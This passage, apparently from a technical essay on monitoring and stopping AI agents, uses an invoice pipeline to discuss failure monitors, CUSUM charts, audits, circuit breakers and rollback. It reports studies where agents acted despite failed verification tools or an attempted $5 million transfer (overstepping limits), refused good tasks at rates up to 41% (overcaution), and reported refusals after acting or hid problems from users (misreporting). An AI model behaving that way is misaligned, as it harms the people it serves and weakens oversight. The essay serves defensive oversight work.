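Training on labelled outcomes explains another part. The probes learned from hundreds of runs of the same agent on similar tasks, while stated confidence involves no such training. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads a coding agent's last three actions and their results. Training it on labelled runs raised its AUROC at step 5 from 0.49 to 0.64. But labels can't make up for a poor signal, since classifiers that combined five confidence measures did no better than stated confidence alone in the research tasks.

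"Early" also means different things in different experiments. More than a third of the runs in the six-gate experiment ended within two rounds, so the first round was often close to the end. The research runs averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the benchmark, and could make up to 80 tool calls. The research agents often switched from one line of search to another, so the outcome stayed open for longer. A run's final length is also unknown while the agent is working, so a live check can't be timed by the fraction of the run completed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one coding monitor scored 0.63 when they checked it a quarter of the way through each run, but only 0.57 at a fixed turn that came about as early. The extra accuracy came largely from the run's final length.

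Model size also affects how well a run's outcome can be predicted early. On the same collection of coding tasks, AUROC after ten turns was 0.64 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.57 for one with 405 billion. Small models may make more obvious mistakes at the start.

The table's last column probably matters most. Like an anomaly score, a probe can do well across different tasks by detecting which ones are hard, and activations contain enough information for that. In coding runs, they were enough to identify the software project almost perfectly, but barely enough to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task. Nobody has compared attempts at the same task in TextCraft and WebShop, so we don't know how much of the 0.86 reflects difficulty. Difficulty can't fully explain the contrast with stated confidence, which was also tested across different questions and still did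 poorly.

No experiment changed these factors one at a time. A company that runs a strong hosted model on invoices should expect a figure closer to 0.64 than to 0.86 in the first few steps.

A signal that suggests an invoice is difficult can justify sending it to a clerk, but restarting the agent doesn't make the invoice easier. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 coding runs and simulated a restart after 20,000 tokens, with a limit on the total tokens for both attempts. Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks and used fewer tokens in 216 of 224 set-ups. In one set-up, with a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 46.2% of tasks, while restarting the less promising half of the runs solved 41.5%. Waiting until 40,000 tokens to restart would have thrown away twice as much work, and AUROC within a task had risen only to 0.54 by then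 in the largest collection.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate an early monitor must be for an agent to solve more tasks by stopping runs and using the saved tokens elsewhere. Under two of their token budgets, the monitor needed an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, but the early monitors they tested had 0.50 to 0.55. Choosing which tasks to attempt helped far more. With one model and a budget of two million tokens, the agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn and 162 when it favoured tasks that another model had often solved and that needed few tokens from the model in use.

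### When the tasks change

Each way of setting a threshold limits false halts only under certain conditions:

| Threshold | What it limits | What can break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Set separately for each check | False halts at that check | Adding another check |
| Conformal, on each run's highest score | False halts per run, averaged over calibration samples | An unlucky sample, or a monitor tuned on the same runs |
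| Binomial, on each run's highest score | False halts per run, with 95% confidence | Runs that resemble one another, or a monitor tuned on the same runs |
| 1/α, on the evidence ratio | False halts in a run of any length | Errors in the estimated ratio |

All four limits can fail when the kind of task changes, because each relies on new good runs resembling the old ones. In the StopLoss experiment, Liang and colleagues used the highest scores of 90 successful coding runs to set a threshold meant to stop at most 5% of good runs. When they applied it to GPT-5.6 Luna on two other sets of coding tasks, it stopped 1.0% of good runs on SWE-bench Verified but 27.8% (40 of 144) on part of SWE-bench Pro, where runs cost more.

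This was not visible in the AUROC, which at step 5 was 0.64 on Verified and 0.65 on Pro. The monitor still ranked the runs about equally well, but the old threshold was now in the wrong place. At the same rate, an invoice company that expected to hold 475 good payments a day would hold about 2,640.

The monitor still cut the cost per solved task on Pro by 24%, because stopping expensive runs reduced spending by a larger percentage than it reduced the number of solved tasks. But this measure leaves out the 40 lost tasks, and a company that has to pay every invoice would need to redo them.

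A smaller change, in the proportions of existing kinds of task, can do similar damage. Suppose the company calibrates on 9,500 good invoices, of which 9,000 are domestic and 500 are foreign. The trigger stops 5% of the domestic ones and every foreign one. That makes 950 false halts, which just meets the company's 10% limit, but a clerk has to handle every foreign invoice. If the number of good foreign invoices then doubles and the total stays the same, false halts rise to 1,425, or 15%.

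A separate threshold for foreign invoices would fix this, but it needs its own calibration runs. By the formula for n good runs, you need at least 29 good runs on foreign invoices to promise that the trigger will stop at most 10% of such runs, even if it stops none of the 29.

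## When should the whole pipeline stop rather than one run?

All the triggers so far judge one run at a time. But silent failures often share a cause, such as a new model version, an edited prompt, a supplier's new invoice layout or a database that has begun returning old records. Any of these can spoil hundreds of runs, and holding the bad runs one by one doesn't fix the cause. A rule for the whole pipeline can also use weaker evidence, because a rise in flags across several hundred invoices can be strong evidence of a problem even if a single flag is not.

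### Changes that reach many runs

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding agent in spring 2026 to three changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added a prompt line limiting the length of replies. Each change reached different users at a different time. The complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and internal tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. A broader test later showed a 3% drop from the prompt line, which no single session could have revealed. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first.

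A company that rents its model may not be told when the provider changes something. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses where providers serve a model) and compared the token probabilities returned. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The providers they asked about earlier suspected changes did not confirm any. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, report that a provider confirmed one of their alerts and said it had switched hardware after a machine failed. Like a high anomaly score, such an alert doesn't show that the agent's work is wrong, so the company also has to monitor its own runs.

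### Wald's test

A lasting rise in the flag rate might justify stopping the whole pipeline, but a single flag does not. The detector from the cost calculation has a recall of 63% and a false-halt rate of 10%. If 5% of invoices fail, it flags 12.7% of all invoices (0.05 × 0.63 + 0.95 × 0.10). If 20% fail, it flags 20.6%.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced a test that chooses between two such explanations as the data arrive. For each invoice, the company divides the probability of the detector's result in a faulty pipeline by its probability in a healthy one, takes the natural logarithm, and adds it to a running total. A flag adds ln(0.206/0.1265), or +0.488, and no flag adds ln(0.794/0.8735), or −0.095. The test ends when the total reaches an upper limit, and the company concludes that the pipeline is faulty, or a lower limit, and it concludes that the pipeline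 is healthy.

About five unflagged invoices offset one flag. In a healthy pipeline, the total falls by an average of 0.022 per invoice. In a faulty one, it rises by an average of 0.206 × 0.488 − 0.794 × 0.095, or about 0.025. At an upper limit of ln(1000), about 6.9, the results are 1,000 times as likely in a faulty pipeline as in a healthy one. At most one healthy sequence in 1,000 ever reaches this limit, by the same gambling argument as for repeated checks inside one run. A faulty pipeline reaches it after roughly 6.9/0.025, or about 280 invoices. If the 10,000 invoices arrive evenly over 24 hours, that takes about 40 minutes, during which about 56 invoices go wrong instead of the usual 14.

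With a lower limit of −3, which gives about a 5% chance of missing the fault, the test clears a healthy pipeline after about 140 invoices on average. A test with a fixed sample size would need about 450 for the same error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

### Page's CUSUM chart

Wald's test gives one answer and ends, but a pipeline can break on any day. If the company simply kept adding, the total would drop by about 217 on each healthy day, and a fault the next morning would need some 8,800 invoices to bring it back to zero. The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

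**Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ)**

Here xₙ is +0.488 if the detector flags invoice n and −0.095 if it doesn't. If S starts at zero and the results are flag, pass, pass, flag, S becomes 0.49, 0.39, 0.30 and then 0.78. Nine passes in a row would then bring it back to zero. The alarm sounds when S reaches the threshold.

Because the chart runs indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm, and the useful measure is how often it does. At a threshold of 6.9, a healthy pipeline produces about one false alarm per 57,000 invoices, or one every six days. Raising the threshold to 11.1 reduces that to about one a year but lengthens the delay in detecting a real fault from roughly 280 invoices to 450. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned for long enough. It restates the classical result that, when the threshold is high, CUSUM's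 worst-case delay is close to the shortest possible among rules with the same limit on false alarms.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If failures rise from 5% to only 10%, the chart needs about 2,400 invoices at the lower threshold and about 10,000 at the higher one.

The company also has to decide whether to update the 12.7% baseline. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated agents that learn from one another. Limits fixed at the start raised alarms about ordinary learning. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps avoided these alarms, but mostly missed an agent that turned hostile gradually over 800 steps. The company could miss a slow decline in the same way if it resets its baseline every week.

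### Runs that resemble one another

These figures assume that runs are independent, meaning that one flag doesn't make the next more likely while the failure rate stays the same. Suppose instead that invoices arrive in groups of ten from one supplier, and that the detector flags either all ten or none. The flag rate is still 12.7%, but each group now raises S by 4.9 or lowers it by 1.0, so two flagged groups close together can set off the alarm. At a threshold of 6.9, false alarms would occur about once every 300 invoices instead of once every 57,000.

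Real invoices would fall between these extremes. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) measured a similar effect when comparing eight equally good systems on simulated tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference in 18.8% of trials, compared with 3.5% when they analysed the results by repository. The invoice company could likewise count each supplier's group of invoices as one observation, although this slows detection. It could also replay several months of past invoices in their original order and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

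### Checking a random sample against the truth

Even with independent runs, the alarm shows only that the detector flags more invoices. If a new mix of documents raised the false-halt rate from 10% to 18.4%, the flag rate would reach 20.6% with failures still at 5%. The chart could also miss a real rise in failures, which is worse. If a new model's failures looked so normal that the detector flagged only 10% of them, the same as its usual false-halt rate, the flag rate would stay at 10% however many invoices failed, and the chart would raise no alarm.

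An audit avoids both problems. A clerk picks invoices at random, including ones the detector passed, and checks each against evidence from outside the agent. At six minutes each, 100 checks take ten hours. If the company treats 11 or more wrong invoices as an alarm, it gets these results:

| True failure rate | Wrong invoices expected in 100 | Chance of finding 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 1% |
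| 10% | 10 | 42% |
| 20% | 20 | 99% |

A sample of 100 easily distinguishes a 20% failure rate from a 5% one, but often misses a doubling of the rate. If the clerk finds five errors, the true rate could be from 1.6% to 11.3%. Finding none makes a rate above 3% unlikely, but doesn't show that it is below 1%. And if a fault ruins one kind of invoice that makes up 1% of the total, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no invoices of that kind.

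An audit gives far more information than a flag. In Wald's test, a confirmed error adds ln(0.20/0.05), or 1.39, and a correct invoice subtracts 0.17, so a faulty pipeline reaches the threshold of 6.9 after about 50 audits instead of 280 flags. But at 100 audits a day, those 50 take half a day, during which 5,000 invoices go through. Flags therefore give a warning sooner, and audits can then check whether it is correct.

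The company can audit invoices at different rates. Clerks already check every held invoice, so it could audit 1% of the released ones and count each error found there as 100. If clerks find 315 errors among the held invoices and two among 87 audited ones, the estimate is 315 + 200 = 515 errors, or about 5% of the day's invoices. One day's estimate is rough, because two errors in 87 are consistent with anywhere from about 25 to 700 errors among all the released invoices.

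Ameur and colleagues recommend a refinement that starts from a model's prediction for every run and uses the audited runs to correct it. On a partly simulated benchmark, adjusting a judge's verdicts with one fixed pair of error rates produced errors of up to 24.5 percentage points in an agent's estimated success rate. With random audits, the average error for every agent stayed below 0.3 points. They also found that an ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after every run, contained the true value throughout in only 53.5% of simulated streams. An interval designed for continual checking did so in 99.5%, but was wider.

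### A signal that has stopped working

The audit can also measure the detector's recall, because it finds failures that the detector missed. One day's 100 invoices contain only about five failures, and even a working detector, with a recall of 63%, would flag two or fewer of them 27% of the time. After 20 days there would be about 100 failures, of which a working detector should have flagged about 63. If it flagged only 40, its recall has fallen. Clerks who see only held invoices can't discover this, because the missed failures never reach them.

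A new agent version is an obvious time to check. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that correcting a judge with error rates measured on the previous version made comparisons worse on every dataset, and recommends a fresh random audit for each release. Thresholds also become outdated. When a question-answering system in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) switched to a smaller model, keeping the old model's calibration let the miss rate rise to 16.4%, against a target of 10%. Calibrating on fresh data held it at 9.9%.

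If the signal comes from a judge model's scores, a fall could come from either the agent or the judge, because the provider may change the judge without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the judge regularly re-score fixed examples that people have already rated. Changes in the agent can't affect those examples, so a shift in their scores points to the judge. On one dataset, the method detected a real change of judge model in all 60 trials when it used 200 examples and re-scored one after every five new items, but in only four when it used 50 examples and re-scored one after every 20 items.

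Li also tested what the paper calls the industry's usual practice, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores after each observation. This raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. A close relative of CUSUM, with its threshold set on unchanged streams, raised a false alarm on 8% but detected the subtle change of judge in only 8% of trials. A test based on accumulated betting evidence raised a false alarm on 3% and detected the change in 97% of trials. The data were archived ratings of chatbot answers and summaries, so the rates may differ for invoices.

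### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because ordinary software sent valid orders that nobody wanted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician had copied new order-routing code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a reused setting switched on an old function that no longer detected when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

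That is about 19,000 trades per customer order, so even a crude check on that ratio would have exposed the fault almost at once. Knight had no adequate control comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it, and no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. One account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

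Staff then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At first, disconnecting the eighth server would have stopped the problem, but nobody knew it was the source. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers send unwanted orders too. A narrow halt works only if a person or an automatic check can locate the fault. Knight was losing an average of $10 million a minute, too much to keep trading while it searched.

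The invoice company has more time to stop the pipeline. In the 40 minutes the chart takes to reach 6.9, the fault lets through about 15 extra wrong payments, which cost roughly €3,100.

### What a full stop costs

Suppose pausing the pipeline costs €1 for each invoice it delays, or about €417 an hour. If 20% of invoices are failing, the trigger on single invoices still catches 63% of the failures, but about 23 more wrong payments than usual go out each hour, costing €4,600. A pause that leads to a repair is then worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real is above about 9% (417/4,600).

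When to stop the whole pipeline depends on how often it breaks. If it breaks once every two months, a threshold of 6.9 produces about ten false alarms for each real one, and pausing barely breaks even. At 11.1, about six alarms in seven are real, and the later alarm lets through only about nine more wrong payments per fault. The higher threshold is clearly better for a full stop, though the lower one could prompt an extra audit. If delaying an invoice costs more than about €11, perhaps because of month-end deadlines, pausing costs more than it saves even when the fault is certain.

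Sending every invoice to a clerk would be a poor substitute for pausing the pipeline. A €20 check pays for itself only if at least 10% of the checked invoices are wrong, and at a 20% failure rate, about 9.3% of the invoices that the detector passes are wrong. Checking all 10,000 invoices would also take 125 clerks.

### Stopping one customer, tool or document type

Often the company can stop only the affected invoices instead of the whole pipeline. Suppose one group of suppliers adopts a new layout, which accounts for 5% of invoices, and the failure rate among those invoices jumps from 5% to 80%. The overall failure rate rises only to 8.75%. At a threshold of 11.1, a chart for the whole pipeline would take about three days to raise an alarm. A separate chart for that layout would raise one after about 53 of its invoices, or two and a half hours. Holding only the invoices with that layout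 would delay 500 invoices a day instead of 10,000.

Li found the same effect in a test where quality fell slightly in just one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the decline, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the items, but separate monitors did. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists suspending a specific feature as one possible response to such an alarm.

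Splitting the pipeline by document type doesn't increase the total number of false alarms much, because each chart covers fewer invoices. But adding a second set of charts by supplier and a third by tool would roughly triple the total. Each chart also needs its own baseline, just as foreign invoices need their own threshold. A supplier who sends ten invoices a day would take more than five days to send the 53 its chart needs.

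The company should stop only one group of runs when that group's chart rises and the others stay flat, provided it can hold that group without disturbing the rest. If the charts for several document types rise together, the cause is probably something they share, such as the model, the prompt or the purchase-order database. Stopping one document type would then leave the agent making the same mistakes on the others. If only the runs that use one tool are affected, the company can cut off that tool and let the remaining invoices through. If it can't find the common factor and the payments can't be reversed, it should stop the whole pipeline.

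## What should happen after a trigger fires?

A company can respond to an alarm in several ways, and what each costs depends on whether the run was good:

| Action | What happens | What a good run loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the output | The agent finishes, but the harness keeps the payment order until a clerk releases it | Time, and a few minutes of a clerk's work |
| Pause before an irreversible step | The harness saves the run's state and asks for approval | The same, and the purchase order may stay locked meanwhile |
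| Retry a step | The agent repeats one action | Usually little, but a wrong answer may replace a right one |
| Roll back | The harness undoes recent changes and the agent continues from there | Some correct work, and possibly the right answer |
| Restart from scratch | A new run begins | All the work, and the result if the new run fails |
| Hand over to a person | A clerk does the rest of the job | The saving from automation |
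| End the run | Nobody continues | All the work, and the invoice stays unpaid |

Each action therefore needs its own threshold. The threshold for holding an invoice is the 10% calculated earlier from a €20 check and a €200 loss. Suppose cancelling the run costs €80 whether or not the payment was right, because someone has to enter the invoice again, explain the delay to the supplier and pay a late fee. The threshold for cancelling is then 80/200, or 40%.

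When 5% of invoices fail, about 25% of those flagged by the detector from the cost calculation are actually wrong. Paying a flagged invoice costs €50 on average, holding it costs €20 and cancelling it costs €80. Although a flag is weak evidence of failure, holding the invoice saves €30 compared with paying it, while cancelling it adds €30. With these figures, holding is cheaper than cancelling however likely the failure is. Ending the run makes more sense when nobody can review it, or when the agent is stuck in a loop and there is nothing to hold.

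A hold also needs a rule for what happens if no clerk responds. If the harness automatically releases held payments after a day, the hold only delays incorrect payments instead of stopping them.

### When does a second attempt help?

A retry saves the clerk's time, but it can't fix every failure. Shi and Assunção (2026) distinguish failures by cause in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* If a task is too hard for most models, a person should take it. If the model is weak, a stronger one might succeed. A retry suits only a bad run, in which the agent failed at something it can usually do.

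The researchers tested whether alarms can tell these causes apart, using 2,840 coding runs by seven models. Monitors that read the first 20 steps of each run had an AUROC of about 0.63. A score that ignored the run and counted how many other models had failed at the same task reached 0.92. Adding a monitor's score to information about the task's difficulty and which model was running barely improved prediction in any of 18 versions. Such an alarm mostly picks out hard tasks and weak models, where a retry is least likely to work.

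Bad runs are still common. In a separate collection where two older models attempted each task several times, differences between attempts accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, so retries could help if an alarm could identify the runs that need them. Switching models helped less, since choosing the better model for each task based on past results raised success by only 0.09 percentage points.

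*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to repair 536 failed runs of three multi-agent systems. Rerunning the whole task up to three times, with or without criticism of the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of the failures. Another method replayed the recorded model replies and tool results up to a suspicious step, added one correction there, and let the agents continue live. It repaired 20.2%. Every run in the test had failed, so the experiment doesn't measure how many successful runs the same treatment would spoil.

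*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates how restarts affect an agent's chance of success. Restarting from the step where a judge model located the failure lowered the expected success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the judge. The newest judges also found a supposed failure in eight out of ten successful runs, and restarting one of those runs lowered its chance of success by 46 points on average.

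A retry can lose less if it keeps some of the earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops coding runs that look likely to fail and starts a new attempt that keeps their file edits. A threshold that stopped 5% of good runs caught too few failures for this to help much, so the researchers also tested thresholds that stopped 10% and 25%. According to Shi and Assunção, restarting without the edits added only 0.2 points. An invoice agent could similarly keep the lines it has read and repeat only the supplier match, as long as the fault isn't in the lines.

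### How warnings spoiled good runs

Vasudev and colleagues found that undoing actions or adding warnings often made agents perform worse, even though the failure predictor was accurate. They tested three models on 100 questions that require combining facts, 30 harder questions for general assistants, and 202 simulated household tasks. Each agent could take 15 actions, and the predictor could trigger up to three interventions. No form of intervention beat the unaided agent on either set of questions. On the harder set, MiniMax-M2.1's score fell from 47% without intervention to between 12% and 17% with it.

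In nearly all the spoiled runs, the harness intervened at the first or second step, when the agent would otherwise have answered correctly straight away. After the harness undid its answer, the agent often took this as a sign that the answer was wrong and began an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interventions, up to the limit of three, and the agent often failed to recover even with many steps left.

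Better timing made the interventions slightly less harmful. Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the first set correctly without interventions, 49% with interventions at random steps (at the predictor's usual rate), and 51% when the predictor chose the steps. Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%. The predictor's AUROC of 0.94 came from only 21 test tasks, so it may have been less accurate than it looked. But even perfect prediction would have added only 4 to 8 points, because the agents often failed to use the correction.

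Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points. That also assumes a perfect judge, but it leaves the first answer intact. The invoice company could similarly run a doubtful invoice again with payment blocked and send it to a clerk if the results differ.

### Two repairs that helped

Dubey had better results when exact checks triggered the repairs. One check was the program that recomputes a run's total, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. When a check failed, the harness returned the agent to its last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there.

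In 55 runs with wrong answers, retrying from that point with no added information recovered 16%. Telling the agent which check had failed, but not the values, recovered 45%. Including the values recovered only 36%, although about half of those messages contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It didn't spoil any correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any of them.

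Retrying didn't fix broken tools because it returned the same bad result. In five runs where the agent was stuck in a loop, the useful action was ending the run, and the harness did this after 10 steps instead of 30.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts an agent to correct any action with an invalid format. If the action is valid, the system checks the last five steps for loops and unsupported reasoning. When it finds a problem, it gives the agent advice based on earlier recoveries from the same kind of problem. After ten more steps, it checks whether the agent has recovered and saves a new lesson only if it has.

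The researchers copied 200 runs at the moment Sentry was about to give advice, then continued one copy of each with the advice and one without. Within ten steps, 60.5% of the advised copies had recovered, compared with 33.5% of the unadvised copies. The advised copy's final score was better in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and tied in 101.

| Experiment | What triggers the repair | What the agent receives | Success without repair | Success with repair |
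|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudev and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.1 on the first question set | Predicted chance of failure above 60% | An undone action or a general warning | 64% | 35% to 39% |
| Dubey | A failed check | An earlier starting point and the name of the check | 52% | 73% |
| Ji and colleagues, coding tasks | An invalid action, a loop or unsupported reasoning | A correct format or specific advice | 20% | 30% |

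Sentry's agents usually failed without help, whereas MiniMax usually succeeded, so interventions could spoil more of MiniMax's runs. This explains only part of the difference, because interventions also hurt Qwen-3-8B on the harder questions, where its success rate was only 19%, though that result comes from just 30 questions.

The quality of the evidence probably matters more. A failed sum identifies a particular error, while a predicted 60% chance of failure gives the agent nothing specific to fix. Sentry's results are consistent with this. On a shopping task, the average score was 0.468 with the full system, 0.170 for the unaided agent, and 0.136 with a version that gave advice at every scheduled check, whether or not anything was wrong.

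Sentry's gains are only partly relevant to silent failures because some of them come from correcting invalid actions, which are visible errors. Without that correction, the shopping score fell to 0.297. One of the four benchmarks also alerts the agent to every wrong action, which no invoice system can do. Dubey's checks are closer to what the company needs, but they work only where the harness can recompute the answer. If the lines on an invoice don't add up to the posted total, it seems worthwhile to tell the agent which check failed and let it retry once. If the only evidence is an unusual run, the company should hold the payment without intervening in the run.

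### Can the agent decide when to stop?

The company could instead tell the agent to stop when it notices a problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, which gave the agent a reason not to act in one of them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

In 1,637 of the runs, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. A necessary tool failed, two sources disagreed, or a record turned out to carry a warning such as a legal hold. The runs ended as follows:

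| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent refused, asked for guidance or reported the problem | 62.6% |
| The reason appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead | 27.6% |
| The agent never came across the reason | 8.6% |
| The agent acted before the reason appeared | 1.2% |

About three-quarters of the failures happened after the agent had received the evidence. In one task, the agent was supposed to cancel a trip only if a tool verified the traveller, but the tool always returned an error. GPT-5.5 called it five times, got five errors and cancelled the trip anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 checked the traveller with a different tool and also cancelled.

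A rule in the cancellation tool would have prevented both. For invoices, the payment tool could refuse any order without a stored result from the supplier check, whatever the agent concludes. Such a rule also helps when the agent never looks for the problem, because the harness carries out the check itself. In another task, only an external limit stopped three models from sending $5 million from a personal account. The transfers failed because the simulated account held less than $5,000.

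Stricter instructions increased both correct stops and wrong refusals. When Gemini 3 Flash was told to verify each request and refuse if anything was wrong, it stopped correctly in 75% of the tasks that called for it, up from 44%, but refused 11.5% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 5.4%. For Claude Opus 4.7, correct stops rose from 79% to 93%, and wrong refusals rose from 19% to 41%. At Opus's 41% rate, the company would have to handle about 3,900 of its 9,500 good invoices some other way.

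The agent's judgement is still useful for problems that no rule covers, such as a handwritten note that an invoice replaces an earlier one. If the agent asks to stop, the payment should therefore go on hold, but the agent shouldn't be able to release a hold that another trigger imposed.

### A circuit breaker for wrong answers

When many runs fail, the company can use a circuit breaker like those in distributed software. The breaker starts closed, letting calls through while it counts failures. If there are too many, say five in the last 20 calls, it opens and rejects new calls immediately. After a fixed wait, it becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

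An ordinary circuit breaker counts errors and timeouts, so it would stay closed while an agent paid the wrong suppliers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that confuses a test system with the live one because their names are similar. Its plan is logical and its commands are valid, so conventional checks miss the mistake. Even if something else opened the breaker, a single wrong payment that returned a normal response would close it again.

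The breaker therefore needs a different definition of failure. *SPL* (2026), a language for combining ordinary code with model calls, lets a programmer turn a judge's verdict into an exception. The program then returns the result with a label such as "hallucination detected". The language doesn't yet detect hallucinations by itself, so the label's reliability depends on the judge.

For invoices, the breaker could count confirmed errors, such as a payment that disagrees with the supplier's electronic file. Counting every flag as a failure would open the breaker far too often. The detector flags 12.7% of invoices in a healthy pipeline, so about one in ten healthy batches of 20 would contain at least five flags. If the company wants to use flags because they arrive sooner, the CUSUM chart weights them more suitably.

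The half-open state also has to change. Waiting is reasonable for a web service, which often recovers by itself once its load drops. But waiting won't fix a bad prompt or a problem with an unfamiliar invoice layout, so the company should begin trials only after someone has changed something or found that the cause has gone.

One correct trial is weak evidence of a repair, because a pipeline that still fails on 20% of invoices has an 80% chance of passing it. Requiring 14 correct trials in a row would cut that chance to 4%, but a healthy pipeline with a 5% failure rate would pass only 49% of the time. A better rule is to run 50 trials and resume if no more than five are wrong. The healthy pipeline would then pass 96% of the time, and the faulty one 5% of the time. A partial repair is harder to detect, since a pipeline with a 10% failure rate would pass 62% of the time.

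A clerk has to check each trial against outside evidence, and the harness has to hold the payments until the check is done. At six minutes each, 50 checks take one clerk five hours, or five clerks one hour. If the fault affected one invoice layout, the trials should come from that layout and include some of the invoices that originally failed. If that layout makes up 5% of invoices, a random sample of 50 would contain only about two or three of them.

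### Half-finished changes

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In one task from the study by Liu and colleagues, seven models rightly stopped and pointed out that the instructions for rebooking a flight contradicted each other, but they had already cancelled the traveller's original flight.

Rolling back is easy in a simulation, where the harness can restore an earlier state. Luan and colleagues warn that their replay method works only if outside systems are also reset, isolated or restored. For example, deleting the agent's last message doesn't reverse a bank payment the agent has already made.

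The invoice agent should read and check first, prepare its changes as a draft, and pay only after every check has passed. If the ledger and the purchase-order database can't accept their changes together, each change needs a matching correction, such as reopening an order that the agent has marked as used. The harness should save these corrections during the run so it can apply them in reverse order after a halt. If a correction fails, a clerk has to finish the corrections.

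The hardest case is a payment with an unknown result, such as when the connection breaks just after the agent sends the order. Retrying might pay the supplier twice, while giving up might leave the supplier unpaid. If every attempt carries the same payment reference and the bank rejects duplicates, the harness can safely send the order again. Otherwise, it has to check with the bank whether the payment went through before retrying.

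### What a halt should record

*SABLE* (2026), a system in which models design analogue circuits, stores a machine-readable reason each time a run ends, so its developers could start their failure analysis by counting these reasons. One category covers runs in which the model kept proposing the same failed design, and another covers errors in the software that connects to the model.

The record of an invoice halt should include the trigger, the signal's value, the threshold, and the model and prompt versions. It should also list the changes the agent had made and which of them the harness reversed. This information has to come from the tool log and the affected systems, because the agent's own account can be wrong or incomplete. The agents tested by Liu and colleagues gave a refusal after taking the action in 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped. In another 17.8%, they took no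 action but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong.

The same record should include whether the clerk found the held payment to be correct, so that the company can measure the trigger's precision and adjust the threshold. If the company cancels the run instead, it may never learn whether the payment would have been correct.

The harness also needs the record so that it can resume safely. Three days after a hold, the supplier may have a new bank account, or a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand. The clerk's approval covers only the facts the clerk saw, so the harness should repeat its checks just before it sends the money.
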